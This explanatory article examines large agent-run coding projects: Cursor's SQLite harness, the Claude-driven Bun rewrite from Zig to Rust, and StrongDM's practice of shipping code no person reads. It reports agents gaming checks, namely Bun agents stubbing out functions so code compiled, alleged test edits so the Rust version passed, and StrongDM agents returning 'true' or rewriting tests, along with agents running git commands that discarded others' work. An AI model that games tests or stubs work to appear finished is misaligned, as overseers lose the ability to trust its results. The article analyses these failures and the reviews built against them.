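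| Fable 5 plans, Composer 2.5 works | 100% with 64,305 lines | 100% with 9,908 lines | $2,234 |

With Grok 4.5, the old harness made 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times as many as the new one, and had about one merge conflict for every commit. In its most contested file, 1,173 agents caused 7,771 conflicts, compared with 47 conflicts in the new run's most contested file.

The agents did better because they interfered with each other much less. Cursor had also written a new version-control program that can handle 1,000 commits a second, but the new run made only about eight commits a minute, so that speed can't explain the result.

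### How the new harness keeps agents apart

Lin calls it "split-brain design" when two planners don't know about each other and build the same thing in different ways. In the old Grok run, this produced three separate packages for SQL, the language of database queries. Suppose one planner's workers store dates as text and another's store them as numbers. Each piece may work by itself, but a query that compares the two kinds of date gives the wrong answer. To address this, Cursor now instructs planners to make design decisions before they delegate, and to ensure that no two subplanners have to decide the same question. In the date example, the root planner would choose the format and tell both subplanners.

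Planners that know about each other can still disagree about what the code should do, and then they keep changing the same files back and forth. Merging the files doesn't resolve the disagreement. The new harness has agents write their decisions in shared design documents. Code that depends on a decision includes a reference to its document, and the compiler checks that the reference is valid. If two documents contradict each other, another agent merges them, and the references show which code has to change.

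Workers' edits also conflict when they change the same lines. In January, Lin wrote that workers could handle these conflicts themselves. By July, Lin had found that they were bad at it and tended to overwrite the other agent's change or give up their own. A third agent now resolves each conflict for them.

Very large files make these problems worse. Many agents each add a little code to the same file, and none is responsible for keeping it short, so it becomes slow to process and constantly causes conflicts. A worker can now flag such a file, and the system then blocks new commits to it while another agent splits it into smaller files.

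Agents were also reluctant to change core code, even when it needed changing. Lin thinks they learned this caution from working on existing projects alongside people. The new harness allows an agent to break things on purpose. If the database's basic record format needs another field, for example, a worker can add it, even outside its own task, and leave a comment explaining why. All code that relies on the old format then fails to compile. The agents responsible for that code follow the errors to the comment and update their parts. This depends on a strict compiler, and a change that compiles but alters the meaning of a field would not alert anyone.

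### Cheaper workers and expensive planners

Workers used at least 69 percent of the tokens in every run and more than 90 percent in most, so the price of the worker model largely determined the cost. The GPT-5.5 workers cost $9,373, while the Composer 2.5 workers in the run with Opus 4.8 as the planner cost $411. Opus used a small share of the tokens in that run but accounted for about two-thirds of the bill.

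Lin concludes that only a few moments in a large project require a frontier model, such as dividing up the work and making the main design decisions. After that, cheaper models can follow instructions. According to The Decoder, however, Composer 2.5 performs about as well as GPT-5.5 on benchmarks at a much lower price. The experiment therefore shows that a cheap, capable model can do the work, but not that a less capable one can.

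The choice of planner also affects how many tokens the workers use. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it used so few tokens that its planning cost slightly less. Its workers used several times as many tokens as Opus's workers, and the whole run cost $895 more. Lin doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps Fable 5 gave its workers less detailed instructions, which left them more to work out.

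Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 without pairing either with a cheaper model. The runs cost $5,153 and $20,057, respectively. Cursor graded them only informally, so we can't tell whether the extra spending produced better software. The codebase that Lin invites readers to inspect comes from the Opus-only run, so it is less useful for checking the results in the table.

### What could have inflated the results

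SQLite's source code is public, so the models probably saw it in training, just as Carlini's models had probably seen GCC's source code. The models working on SQLite may also have seen its test suite, which could have raised the scores. But that probably doesn't explain the gap between the harnesses, because both used the same models.

The comparison can't show which of Cursor's changes helped, because the new harness had new instructions, version control, design documents and reviewers all at once. Cursor had also seen the old harness struggle with SQLite before building the new one, so some of the improvements may suit this task particularly well. Lin gives only one result for each combination of models, so the variation between runs is unknown. Cursor had meant to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but dropped it after "runaway spirals" that no other model had produced. The new harness may therefore need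 adjusting for each new model.

The test suite checks only whether queries return the right answers, not whether the database is fast or keeps its data safe in a power cut. A 4,645-line engine could therefore answer every query correctly and still be a poor replacement for SQLite.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, because it sells agents and Composer 2.5 is its own model. SpaceX, which develops Grok, bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion. The cheapest combinations in the table all use Composer or Grok. The comparison between harnesses is more convincing than the one between models, because the harness that did worse was an older Cursor product.

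### Why two reviewers can miss the same fault

Lin suspects that review contributed a lot to the quality of the new runs. Cursor tried some reviewer agents that saw everything the worker had written while doing the task, some that saw only the finished work, and some that saw only the codebase. It also tried running reviewers on different models. No single kind of reviewer caught everything, but Lin found that they worked well together.

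Suppose a worker misreads the manual's rule for comparing text with numbers and explains its reasoning. A reviewer that reads the explanation may find it convincing, while one that sees only the code and the manual has to interpret the rule for itself. If the worker instead says it will handle empty values later and then forgets, a reviewer that has read this is more likely to notice the omission. Two reviewers with the same information would tend to catch one of these faults and miss the other.

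How much a second reviewer helps depends on how often both miss the same fault. If each misses a fault with probability p and their misses are independent, both miss it with probability p². If one reviewer always misses exactly what the other misses, the probability is p. The correlation r measures where a pair lies between these two cases:

P(both miss) = p² + r · p(1 − p)

With p = 0.2, each reviewer misses 200 out of 1,000 faults. Both miss 40 of them (4 percent) if r = 0, and 120 (12 percent) if r = 0.5. If r = 1, they miss the same 200, so the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. Lin doesn't report how correlated the errors of Cursor's reviewers are, but several studies have measured shared errors between models.

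*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. A model that graded other models' answers also overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted mistakes it would have made too.

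Choosing models from different families seems to help less than one might expect. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge whether simple claims were true, and estimated each model's judgment from its internal activity. The correlation between errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. With p = 0.2, lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 in the formula reduces the share of faults that both reviewers miss from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Keeping r at 0.36 and improving both reviewers to p = 0.15 reduces it to 6.8 percent. In the experiment, both models accepted 9.8 percent of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9 percent in cross-family pairs. A second way of reading the models' internal activity gave 8.4 and 8.9 percent, so pairing different families had no consistent benefit.

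Adding more models runs into the same limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families voted on how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were about as informative as two independent ones. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better. Code review is more forgiving than voting because a reviewer can report a fault that all the others missed, instead of being outvoted, though this also leads to more false alarms.

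In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) studied review more directly, with 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer.

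Song found less support for giving reviewers different information. A fresh Claude session that saw only the finished work did about as well as the session that had produced it, and the two found largely the same errors. Hiding the original request seemed to help two weaker models slightly, but not GPT-5.4. The study is small, all the material was in Korean, and Song could not verify some of the records. Sion and April got better results from a verifier with a fresh context, perhaps partly because it wrote tests, while Song's reviewers only read the work.

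The most useful evidence for software comes from programs that agents wrote separately. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote the same missile-launch program. Various agents and models wrote 48 versions in three programming languages, and each version processed a million random inputs. At least two versions failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently.

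Using several versions still helped. A single version failed on 387 inputs on average, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed on 131, and more than two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were ambiguous or particularly hard to implement. Another model may well misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, so rewriting the sentence is likely to help more than adding another reviewer.

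## Translating the Bun runtime from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and it also installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. It has 22 million downloads a month, whereas nobody depended on Carlini's compiler or Cursor's database. Jarred Sumner founded Bun in 2021 and wrote it in the programming language Zig. Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code runs on Bun, bought it in December 2025. In May 2026, agents translated Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days.

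Most of what outsiders know about the work comes from the post *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Sumner works for Anthropic, and a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5 did much of the translation, so Sumner and the company both benefit if the project looks successful. But the post describes many mistakes, and the code is public, so critics have been able to check parts of the account.

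### Why Bun leaked memory and crashed

JavaScript has a garbage collector, which frees memory that a program no longer needs. In Zig, the programmer has to write the instruction that frees each piece of memory. Bun uses both approaches. If its code never frees a piece of memory, the program leaks memory and its memory use slowly grows. If its code frees memory that something still uses, the program may read or overwrite whatever now occupies that space, an error called a use-after-free. Freeing the same memory twice, called a double-free, can cause similar damage.

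The last Zig version, 1.3.14, fixed faults of all three kinds. One function for encrypted connections leaked about 6.5 kilobytes of memory per call, and Bun could crash if a program reset a compression stream while another thread was still writing to it.

Rust gives every piece of memory an owner and frees it automatically when the owner goes out of use. Other code can borrow a reference to the memory. Each reference has a lifetime, the part of the program in which it is valid, and the compiler's borrow checker rejects any program in which a reference could outlive the memory. Many faults that would have crashed a user's server therefore become errors that the programmer sees before the code runs. Rust can't prevent all such faults, and in Anderson's *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI* (2026), Sumner says that the team must still catch leaks from references held too long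 and faults that arise when Bun's code calls JavaScript that calls back into Bun.

Sumner had considered a strict style guide for the Zig code, or a move to C++, but both would have relied on reviewers to notice violations. A rewrite by hand seemed out of the question. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew it well would need about a year, during which users would get no fixes or new features. He decided to spend a week finding out whether the new model could do the rewrite.

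### A guide, a table and three trial files

Sumner chose to translate everything at once, since a gradual change would have required temporary code to connect the two languages. He also wanted the Rust to look like a mechanical translation of the Zig, with the same architecture and data structures, so that the team would still recognize its code and a reviewer could compare the two versions side by side. The team could make it read like ordinary Rust later.

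Before any agent wrote code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide of roughly 600 lines. Gergely Orosz quotes some of its rules in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* One forbids agents from using raw pointers (memory addresses that Rust's borrow checker doesn't track) merely to avoid the checker's errors. Agents could reorganize code to satisfy the checker, but had to leave a note where they did.

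The guide could not specify how long each reference stays valid, because Zig code doesn't record this. For example, a record of a download might contain the address of a network connection. The download might own the connection, share it with other downloads, or only borrow it for a moment, and each case needs different Rust. Agents traced how the program used every field of every data structure and proposed a lifetime for each. Two reviewer agents challenged each proposal, and the results went into a table for the translating agents to consult. More reviewers then looked for contradictions between the guide and the table, and Sumner read through both.

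The first trial covered three of the 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two reviewers checked that it behaved like the original and followed the guide and the table, and a fourth agent made the corrections.

### Sixty-four agents in four folders

The full run went wrong within two minutes because the agents shared a folder and ran Git commands that a programmer working alone uses routinely. One agent ran a command that sets aside every uncommitted edit in the folder, including the other agents' edits. Another ran the command that restores set-aside edits, and a "hard reset" followed, which discards uncommitted edits.

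Carlini and Cursor had given each agent its own copy of the repository, but Bun's is so big that 64 copies would have filled the disk. Sumner instead had Claude change the workflow's instructions so that agents could use Git only to commit a specific file and could not run the compiler or any other slow command. This worked but was too slow, so Sumner split the job across four worktrees (separate working folders of one repository), with 16 agents in each. The agents wrote up to about 1,300 lines a minute. Two reviewers checked every line, but since nobody had compiled anything, none of the program worked yet.

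Zig had compiled Bun as a single unit. Sumner wanted about 100 crates, which Rust can compile separately and therefore faster, but crates can't depend on each other in a circle. After agents had moved code around to break the circles, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The harness compiled each crate once and saved its errors to a file, and the agents worked through them in groups of four. In each group, one agent fixed errors, two reviewed the fixes and one applied the reviewers' corrections. According to Orosz, this phase took about 12 hours, much of it while the team was asleep.

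At first, many of the fixes were useless. The agents had been told to get the crates to compile, so they replaced functions that had errors with empty stubs, which compile but do nothing. They also wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and both habits stopped within a few hours.

### An asynchronous close that would have freed memory twice

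The post shows three of the faults that reviewers caught. One was in the code that starts another program and opens pipes to read its output. When Bun has finished with a pipe, it asks libuv, a library written in C, to close it. The Rust translation held the pipe's record in a "box", a piece of memory with a single owner. Here is what would have happened:

1. Bun asks libuv to close the pipe. Libuv notes the address of the record and returns at once, because it does the actual closing a moment later.
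2. That section of Bun's code ends. The box has gone out of use, so Rust automatically frees the record.
3. Libuv gets around to closing the pipe and uses the record at the old address, which is a use-after-free.
4. Libuv then calls a function in Bun that frees the record, for the second time.

The code compiled because the borrow checker can't detect that a C library has kept the address. It also looked like a faithful translation. Zig frees nothing automatically, so the same steps in Zig would presumably have freed the record once, at step 4. Automatic freeing, the feature that made Rust attractive, turned a correct line into a dangerous one. The fix was to release the box from Rust's ownership without freeing it, so that only step 4 frees the record.

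Sumner calls this method adversarial review. The reviewer was another Claude session with its own context, which saw only the change and none of the author's reasoning, and was instructed to assume that the code was wrong. During the translation itself, reviewers must also have had the Zig file, since they compared the two. Sumner's rationale is that Claude, like a person, wants the code it writes to be merged. As with Cursor's reviewers, the author's explanation might also have persuaded the reviewer.

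The examples show that such reviewers can find subtle faults, but Sumner doesn't report how many they missed or how often they raised false alarms. All of them ran on Claude, so they probably shared some blind spots with the agent that wrote the code, as the studies of correlated errors suggest.

### Repairing the workflow instead of the code

When the agents began writing stubs, Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions. If he had only restored the missing functions himself, the next batch of agents would have stubbed out others. The new rule dealt with both the stubs he had seen and those he hadn't, because every later change had to pass it. The ban on most Git commands worked the same way. Sumner's principle was to fix "the process that generates the code", and with 64 agents writing faster than anyone can read, it is hard to see what else could have worked. But someone has to notice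 that a mistake is recurring, and the method does little about a mistake that occurs only once.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching for such patterns. His own part in the work included:

- deciding to translate everything at once, to keep the old architecture, and to split the code into crates
- working out the porting guide with Claude and reading the table of lifetimes
- reading the agents' output and having Claude edit the workflows when something went wrong
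- checking that the reviewers were catching real differences between the Zig and the Rust, and comparing much of the code himself
- confirming that the tests were really running, trying out commands by hand, and merging the result

He did not read all of it. At ten seconds a line, the million lines would have taken about 2,800 hours.

### The old tests judge the new program

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, and check what Bun does when it runs a program. They don't depend on the language Bun itself is written in, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. On Debian Linux, 60,624 tests made about 1.4 million individual checks. Few projects have tests that describe their intended behavior in such detail.

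The agents began with the command that prints Bun's version number, which crashed. They then repaired one command after another until Bun could run its own tests. Some of these tests fill the disk with gigabytes of data or start 10,000 processes, so the team capped the memory and processor time that tests could use. The machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times anyway. When the tests first ran in CI, 972 test files failed. Two days later the number had fallen to 23. All the tests passed on Linux a day and a half after that, and on May 14 they passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor in a single build.

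The agents could read these tests and could presumably have changed them, so the tests were not held out. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any. heise's *AI Porting* reports a complaint that some old tests were changed so that the Rust version would pass. Such a change would be serious if it hid a fault, but it can also be legitimate. For example, one test gave Bun a settings file with 25,000 nested tables and expected an error message. The Rust version uses less memory for each level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. Sumner doesn't say how the team resolved this. To settle the complaint, someone would have to check each altered test.

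### Six days, 11 days or three and a half months

Reported durations for the translation vary, mainly because people chose different start and end points. devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust* gives six days and a pass rate of 99.8 percent, which describes the work as of May 9. According to Anderson, the pass rate applied only to one version of Linux.

| Figure | What it measures |
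|---|---|
| 6 days, 960,000 lines, 99.8% | Progress by May 9, with the tests run on Linux for x64 processors |
| 9 days | From Sumner's remark of May 5 that the code would probably be thrown out, to the merge |
| 10 days | From the first commit on May 4 to the merge |
| 11 days, 1,009,272 lines, 100% | From May 3 to the merge on May 14, on all six platforms |
| 3½ months | From May 3 to the first stable release on August 20 |
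| 97% | Several of Bun's modules on the tests of Node.js, a rival runtime, in August |

The last row instead measures how closely Bun imitates Node.js. The commit counts also differ. Sumner gives both 6,778 and 6,502, and the difference equals the 276 merges listed in *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the branch.

At Anthropic's list prices, the work up to the merge cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of Zig. The agents wrote 690 million tokens, nearly 700 for each line merged. A line of code takes perhaps 10 or 15 tokens, so most of the output must have been reasoning, reviews and rewriting. Orosz notes that Anthropic paid less, because its prices include a margin. He also quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who called the price "an incredible deal" because no engineer with a salary of that size could have done the work in 11 days.

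A commenter in the Zig forum's discussion of *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* objects that the $165,000 didn't pay for a finished rewrite, because Bun still has to pay to turn the translated code into the ordinary Rust that people produce when they rewrite a program by hand. That seems right, and the figure also excludes Sumner's time and all the team's work between the merge and the release, including 11 rounds of security review by Claude.

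### A slightly faster Bun with 19 regressions

In July, Sumner compared the Rust version with the last Zig version. With the Rust version, web servers handled 3 to 5 percent more requests a second, and builds of web applications ran 2 to 5 percent faster. The Zig version leaked about 3 megabytes each time a program called its bundler, so after 2,000 builds it was using 6,745 megabytes, compared with 609 for the Rust version. The team had tried to fix these leaks in Zig but was not confident enough in the result to merge it. By July, the Rust version had also fixed 128 bugs that remained in the Zig version.

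The translation had introduced 19 known regressions by then, all since fixed. The compiler, two reviewers and the whole test suite had missed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's "assert" and Rust's "debug_assert" both check that something is true, but Zig always evaluates the expression inside the check, while Rust leaves it out of the released version. In one place, that expression also added a file to the list that Bun watches so it can refresh a web page during development. Refreshing therefore worked in the developers' test builds but broke for some users.

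Another regression came from a temporary number that an agent left in the code, with a comment that a later phase would replace it. No one replaced it, so Bun could store only 270,272 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and real projects exceeded that limit. The lower limit also exposed an old bug, copied by the agents from the Zig code, that reached one place past the end of a list. Rust stopped the program at that point, whereas the old Linux and macOS versions would have overwritten other memory.

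### Kelley's objections

Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, objected to much of Sumner's post the day after it appeared, in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026). Relations between the two projects had soured long before, and Kelley writes with open resentment, but several of the technical points deserve an answer.

Kelley asks how the tests could be good enough to justify accepting a million lines of "unreviewed slop" when they had failed to catch so many bugs in the Zig version. The tests can show that the translation still does the things they cover, but not that Bun is correct. In the areas they cover, the translation is therefore roughly as good as the old version. Elsewhere it could be worse, and the 19 regressions show that it sometimes was. Agents reviewed every line and Sumner read many of them, so "unreviewed" goes too far, but no person had read all of the code.

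Kelley also argues that projects in any language get rid of bugs by spending engineering time on them, and points to TigerBeetle, a database written in Zig. In his view, Sumner credits Rust with gains that the team could have had years earlier. Sumner attributes the extra speed to a cross-language optimization that Kelley says Zig has always offered. Sumner's own figures partly support Kelley on the size of the program. The translation saved 6.8 megabytes on Linux, mostly because the Zig code had overused one of the language's features, and later work unrelated to Rust saved more. The release announcement, *Bun 1.4* (Sumner and colleagues, 2026), reports much bigger improvements, such as 13 to 48 percent less memory for web servers, but credits them mainly to changes in memory allocation and garbage collection.

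Sumner says Bun was already doing round-the-clock fuzzing, which feeds a program random input to make it fail, but Kelley says the team had told him it did none. Perhaps the fuzzing began after those conversations. Kelley also asked how long the Rust version takes to compile, given that Zig's own compiler, a program of similar size, builds in 16 seconds. Sumner's post does not include a compile time.

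AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) sides with Sumner. Its author likes Zig but considers the guide, the trial run and the reviewers serious engineering that Kelley should have addressed.

### 13,365 unsafe blocks

Rust programmers can mark a block of code as "unsafe" to do things the compiler cannot check, such as following a raw pointer, but they are then responsible for getting them right. Unsafe code is not necessarily faulty. The Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* finds the keyword in 19 percent of Rust packages, mostly for calls into other languages such as C.

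Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI generated a week after the merge, counts 13,365 unsafe blocks. By devtake's figures, uv, a package manager written in Rust, has 73 in about 350,000 lines. Devtake concludes that Bun has 181 times as many per line, but its own line counts give a ratio of about 92, and 181 is closer to the ratio of the totals. Deno, another JavaScript runtime, is a fairer comparison. *slopcoding at 90k github stars*, a critical post, puts Deno at roughly 3,000 unsafe blocks in 450,000 lines, so Bun has two to three times as many per line, depending on how one counts Bun's lines. This comparison is still not quite fair, because Deno keeps the code that connects it to its JavaScript engine in a separate package.

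Critics say that a program with this much unsafe code has gained little from Rust. Sumner replied in July that only about 4 percent of the code is in unsafe blocks, and that 78 percent of those blocks are a single line, such as a call into a C library. He expects the amount of unsafe code to fall as the team tidies the code, though never to the level of a program written purely in Rust. He also points out that the Zig version had no "unsafe" keyword to search for. All of the Zig code was unchecked in the same sense, so the team can at least use the keyword to find the unchecked code in the Rust version.

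That defense depends on the labels being right, and some were wrong. Within days of the merge, a user reported a fault in a function that stores file paths. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* explains that a program could store a path, free the memory that held its text, and then get a reference to the freed memory when it retrieved the text. The borrow checker should have prevented this, but an unsafe block inside the function created the reference without connecting it to the owner of the memory. The function itself was not marked unsafe, so programmers who used it had no warning. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) describes a proposed fix that adds the missing label.

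This fix makes Bun safer but adds one more "unsafe" to the code, so the raw count is a poor measure of the danger. Bun's audit accordingly recommends first correcting the functions that are declared safe but aren't, then moving about 9,300 unsafe blocks to safe code. Under its plan, about 4,000 would remain permanently. Careful experts make the same kind of mistake. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers found functions in Rust's standard library that break memory safety even when the code calling them is safe.

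### Bun in late 2026

Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June, two months before the stable release. Its median startup time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds, and Sumner says that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside the Claude Code program and concluded that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices.

Other users could try the Rust version early in a test release, and the software company Prisma launched the public beta of its Prisma Compute service on it. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, a complaint by Piirainen, a longtime user, lists the release dates that Sumner announced and missed, starting with July 7. The stable release, Bun 1.4, came out on August 20. In October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced fixes for 166 issues and a built-in checker for TypeScript code. The checker is also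 a translation, of a program written in Go, and it passes all of TypeScript's own conformance tests.

By the end of October, Bun 1.4.4 was running customers' jobs at Trigger.dev, a company that hosts background tasks. The company had also removed Node.js from its Bun images (Allam, *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*, 2026). Upgrading from 1.3 to 1.4 broke four things for one Japanese developer, including a function that no longer existed and a settings file that the new version read more strictly, but all four were easy to fix (エンジニアノート, *Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ*, 2026).

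Rust doesn't protect the parts of Bun that the agents didn't translate. About a fifth of Bun was C++ before the rewrite, and it still relies on many outside libraries. The Hacker News' *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun* (2026) reports a security flaw in a decompression library that Bun shares with Node.js and several other programs. Bun 1.4.4 includes the repaired library.

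The agents have kept working on Bun since the rewrite, now with less direct human prompting. Piirainen counted 15,800 commits by Bun's bot and 790 by Sumner in one month, and more than 5,000 pull requests waiting for a decision. Sumner wrote in August that most pull requests now came from "Claude prompting Claude", whereas six months earlier most had come from people prompting Claude.

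## StrongDM ships code that no person reads

StrongDM sells software that controls who can use a company's servers and databases. A small AI team there decided on principle to stop reading code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) gives the team's two rules: people must not write code, and they must not review it.

The team started in July 2025 with three members: Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer, Jay Taylor, and Navan Chauhan, who had just left college. In late 2024, McCarthy had noticed that work done with a new version of Claude 3.5 tended to improve over long coding jobs, whereas earlier models piled up mistakes until the program collapsed. The team wanted to see how far it could get without writing any code by hand.

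*How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking* (Willison, 2026) describes a visit to the team that October. Its agents were building software to manage users' permissions across several connected services. Willison considered this the last kind of software anyone would expect people to leave unreviewed. In a forum discussion reproduced by frontpage, Willison added that shipping unread code was the AI team's method and "not (yet)" how StrongDM built its core product. So in February 2026, StrongDM's customers were probably not relying on unread code for their main access controls. The team has released some of its own tools, so outsiders can inspect some of the unread code.

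### Agents that returned "true"

The agents didn't get very far without tests, but they took shortcuts when they had them. Suppose a function in access-control software has to decide whether a user may open a database, and the only test tries a user who should get in. An agent can pass that test by making the function return "true" for everybody, which would let any user open the database.

A second test, with a user who should be refused, would catch this. But the tests were in the same codebase as the program, so an agent could also rewrite a test to match faulty code. Larger tests have the same weakness if the agents can edit them.

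The team responded with scenarios, which are stories about what a user does with the software from start to finish. For example, a new employee asks in Slack for access to a spreadsheet, a manager approves it for one day, and the employee opens the spreadsheet but can no longer open it the next day. The team often keeps scenarios outside the codebase as held-out tests. Willison compares this to hiring an outside team of testers, which is expensive but works well.

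An ordinary test either passes or fails. Much of the lab's software contains agents itself, so the same request can lead to different steps and different wording each time. The team therefore runs the scenarios many times and has a language model judge whether each run would probably have satisfied the user. It calls the result "satisfaction":

satisfaction = runs judged satisfactory ÷ all runs

### Copies of Okta, Slack and four other services

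The permissions software has to work with Okta, which handles employees' logins, and with services such as Slack and Google Drive. Thousands of test runs an hour would exceed these services' usage limits, cost money and look like an attack. So the team built the Digital Twin Universe, a set of imitations of Okta, Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. It lets the team repeat a run under identical conditions and try out failures that would be dangerous on a live service.

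Agents wrote these copies, too. As Willison understood it, the team gave them a service's public documentation and had them build a program that answered requests as the service does. Taylor's main idea was to test each copy with the most popular public client libraries for the real service, which are ready-made code that other companies' programs use to connect to it. If Slack's library can log in to the copy, post a message and read the reply, the copy handles those requests correctly, at least in form.

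This is a good check because the agents did not write the library. But it mostly tests whether answers are in the right format. The library would accept a list of channel members even if the list included someone who had left a minute earlier. The team also compares each copy with the live service until it finds no more differences, according to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*. The team presumably has to repeat this whenever the real service changes. In Hacker News' *Software factories and the agentic moment*, a former StrongDM customer predicts that the copies will never match perfectly and will break constantly.

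### What a score of 97 percent can hide

Suppose the team runs 1,000 simulations and the judge accepts 970. If the other 30 failed for unrelated reasons, such as a slow reply or a confusing message, the software might be good enough to release. But suppose all 30 tested one rare case, in which the company closes a contractor's Okta account before the contractor's temporary approval runs out. The software checks only the approval, so the contractor can still open the database.

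| Kind of run | Runs | Satisfactory | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other requests | 970 | 970 | 100% |
| Account closed during an approval | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 1,000 | 970 | 97% |

The software gets this case wrong every time, so a dismissed contractor who discovers the fault can exploit it as often as they like. A 3 percent failure rate might be tolerable if failures affected users at random.

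The score also depends on which runs the team includes. Another 1,000 successful ordinary requests would raise the score to 98.5 percent without fixing anything. If the rare case came up only once in 10,000 runs, as it might in real use, a batch of 1,000 would have a 90 percent chance of missing it and scoring 100 percent.

The judging model can make this worse. If it also treats an approval as valid after the account closes, it will accept all 30 bad runs, and the score will again be 100 percent. If it were too strict and wrongly rejected 2 percent of the good runs, the rejected runs would include about 19 false alarms along with the 30 real failures, making the pattern harder to spot.

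An error in a simulated service can affect every run that uses it. Suppose the team has fixed the fault, and the software now cuts off access when Okta reports a closed account. Suppose also that the copy of Okta reports the closure immediately, but the real service takes several minutes. Every simulation would pass, but real contractors would keep their access for those minutes. More simulations wouldn't reveal the delay because they would all use the same copy.

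A team could partly fix this by scoring each kind of case separately and treating some rules as absolute. For example, ordinary code could check every run for access through a closed account, and a single violation would block the release. McCarthy's post doesn't mention such a rule, and it gives no satisfaction scores or minimum score for release. The check would still cover only the cases that the team simulates, whereas a mathematical proof, where feasible, covers every case.

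### Agents testing agents

A commenter in Hacker News' *Building Attractor* describes a fault that a testing agent could easily miss. A feature must be blocked for users in certain countries. The coding agent writes software that reads the country from an "X-Country" label sent by the user's own program, and documents this. The testing agent follows the documentation, tries several countries and confirms that the software blocks the right ones, but misses that anyone can get around the block by changing the label.

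Another commenter replied that having an agent use the finished product is better than having a second model read the code, because the agent learns what the product does. That seems right for shortcuts like "return true", which fail as soon as somebody tries a case where the answer should be false. This kind of testing doesn't help when the tester never thinks of the case that matters, and user stories mostly describe people who want the software to work, not attackers. A third commenter pointed out that testers rarely try SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an ordinary form, unless somebody who understands the code suggests it.

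Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* makes a related objection. When the same kind of model writes the code and judges it, the writer and the judge may share blind spots, as the studies of correlated errors suggest. Keeping the scenarios away from the coding agents prevents cheating but doesn't solve this problem.

### The case for the method

By October 2025, after three months, the three engineers had a working harness, copies of about six services, and many simulated users going through scenarios. This was before the release of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which Willison regards as much more reliable at coding than earlier models. McCarthy argues that engineers could always have built a full copy of a service to test against, but never proposed it because they knew their managers would refuse to pay for it. Agents now write the copies, which has made such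 tests routine.

These tests can also reveal what a person reading the code might miss, such as what happens when Okta fails halfway through a request. One defender of the method on Hacker News argued that companies already get fairly reliable software from unreliable programmers by surrounding them with tests, reviews and monitoring. The commenter would judge such a system by whether it removes faults faster than it adds them.

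That is a fair standard, but StrongDM has not published the figures needed to apply it. McCarthy's post doesn't report how many faults reached users, how serious they were, or how the results compare with those of a team that reads its code. Several commenters asked for this kind of evidence.

### What outsiders found in the code

The best public evidence is CXDB, a system for storing agents' conversations and tool outputs. The lab released about 32,000 lines of its code but condensed the change history, so outsiders can't see which bugs the agents introduced and later fixed.

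One Hacker News reader spent a few minutes looking at the Rust code and found that in several places it replaced an error with a default value and carried on. Elsewhere, it identified errors by searching their messages for certain words, and one block of code ran to 800 lines. Another user reported that the instructions referred to a ready-made package that didn't exist. A team member thanked the first reader, promised to have agents work on the problems, and acknowledged that human experts could still generally beat the models.

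A few minutes' reading is weak evidence, and the reader wasn't certain that any of these were bugs. But silently ignored errors are worrying in code that only agents check, because the program may seem to work until the missing information matters.

The lab released its coding agent, Attractor, as three detailed specification documents and no code. One reader, who estimated the specification at 6,000 to 7,000 lines, had Claude build the agent from it. The resulting agent worked, and it made a better toy weather app than Claude had made alone. So although the team writes no code, it has to supply a great deal of detail in other forms.

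### A thousand dollars a day

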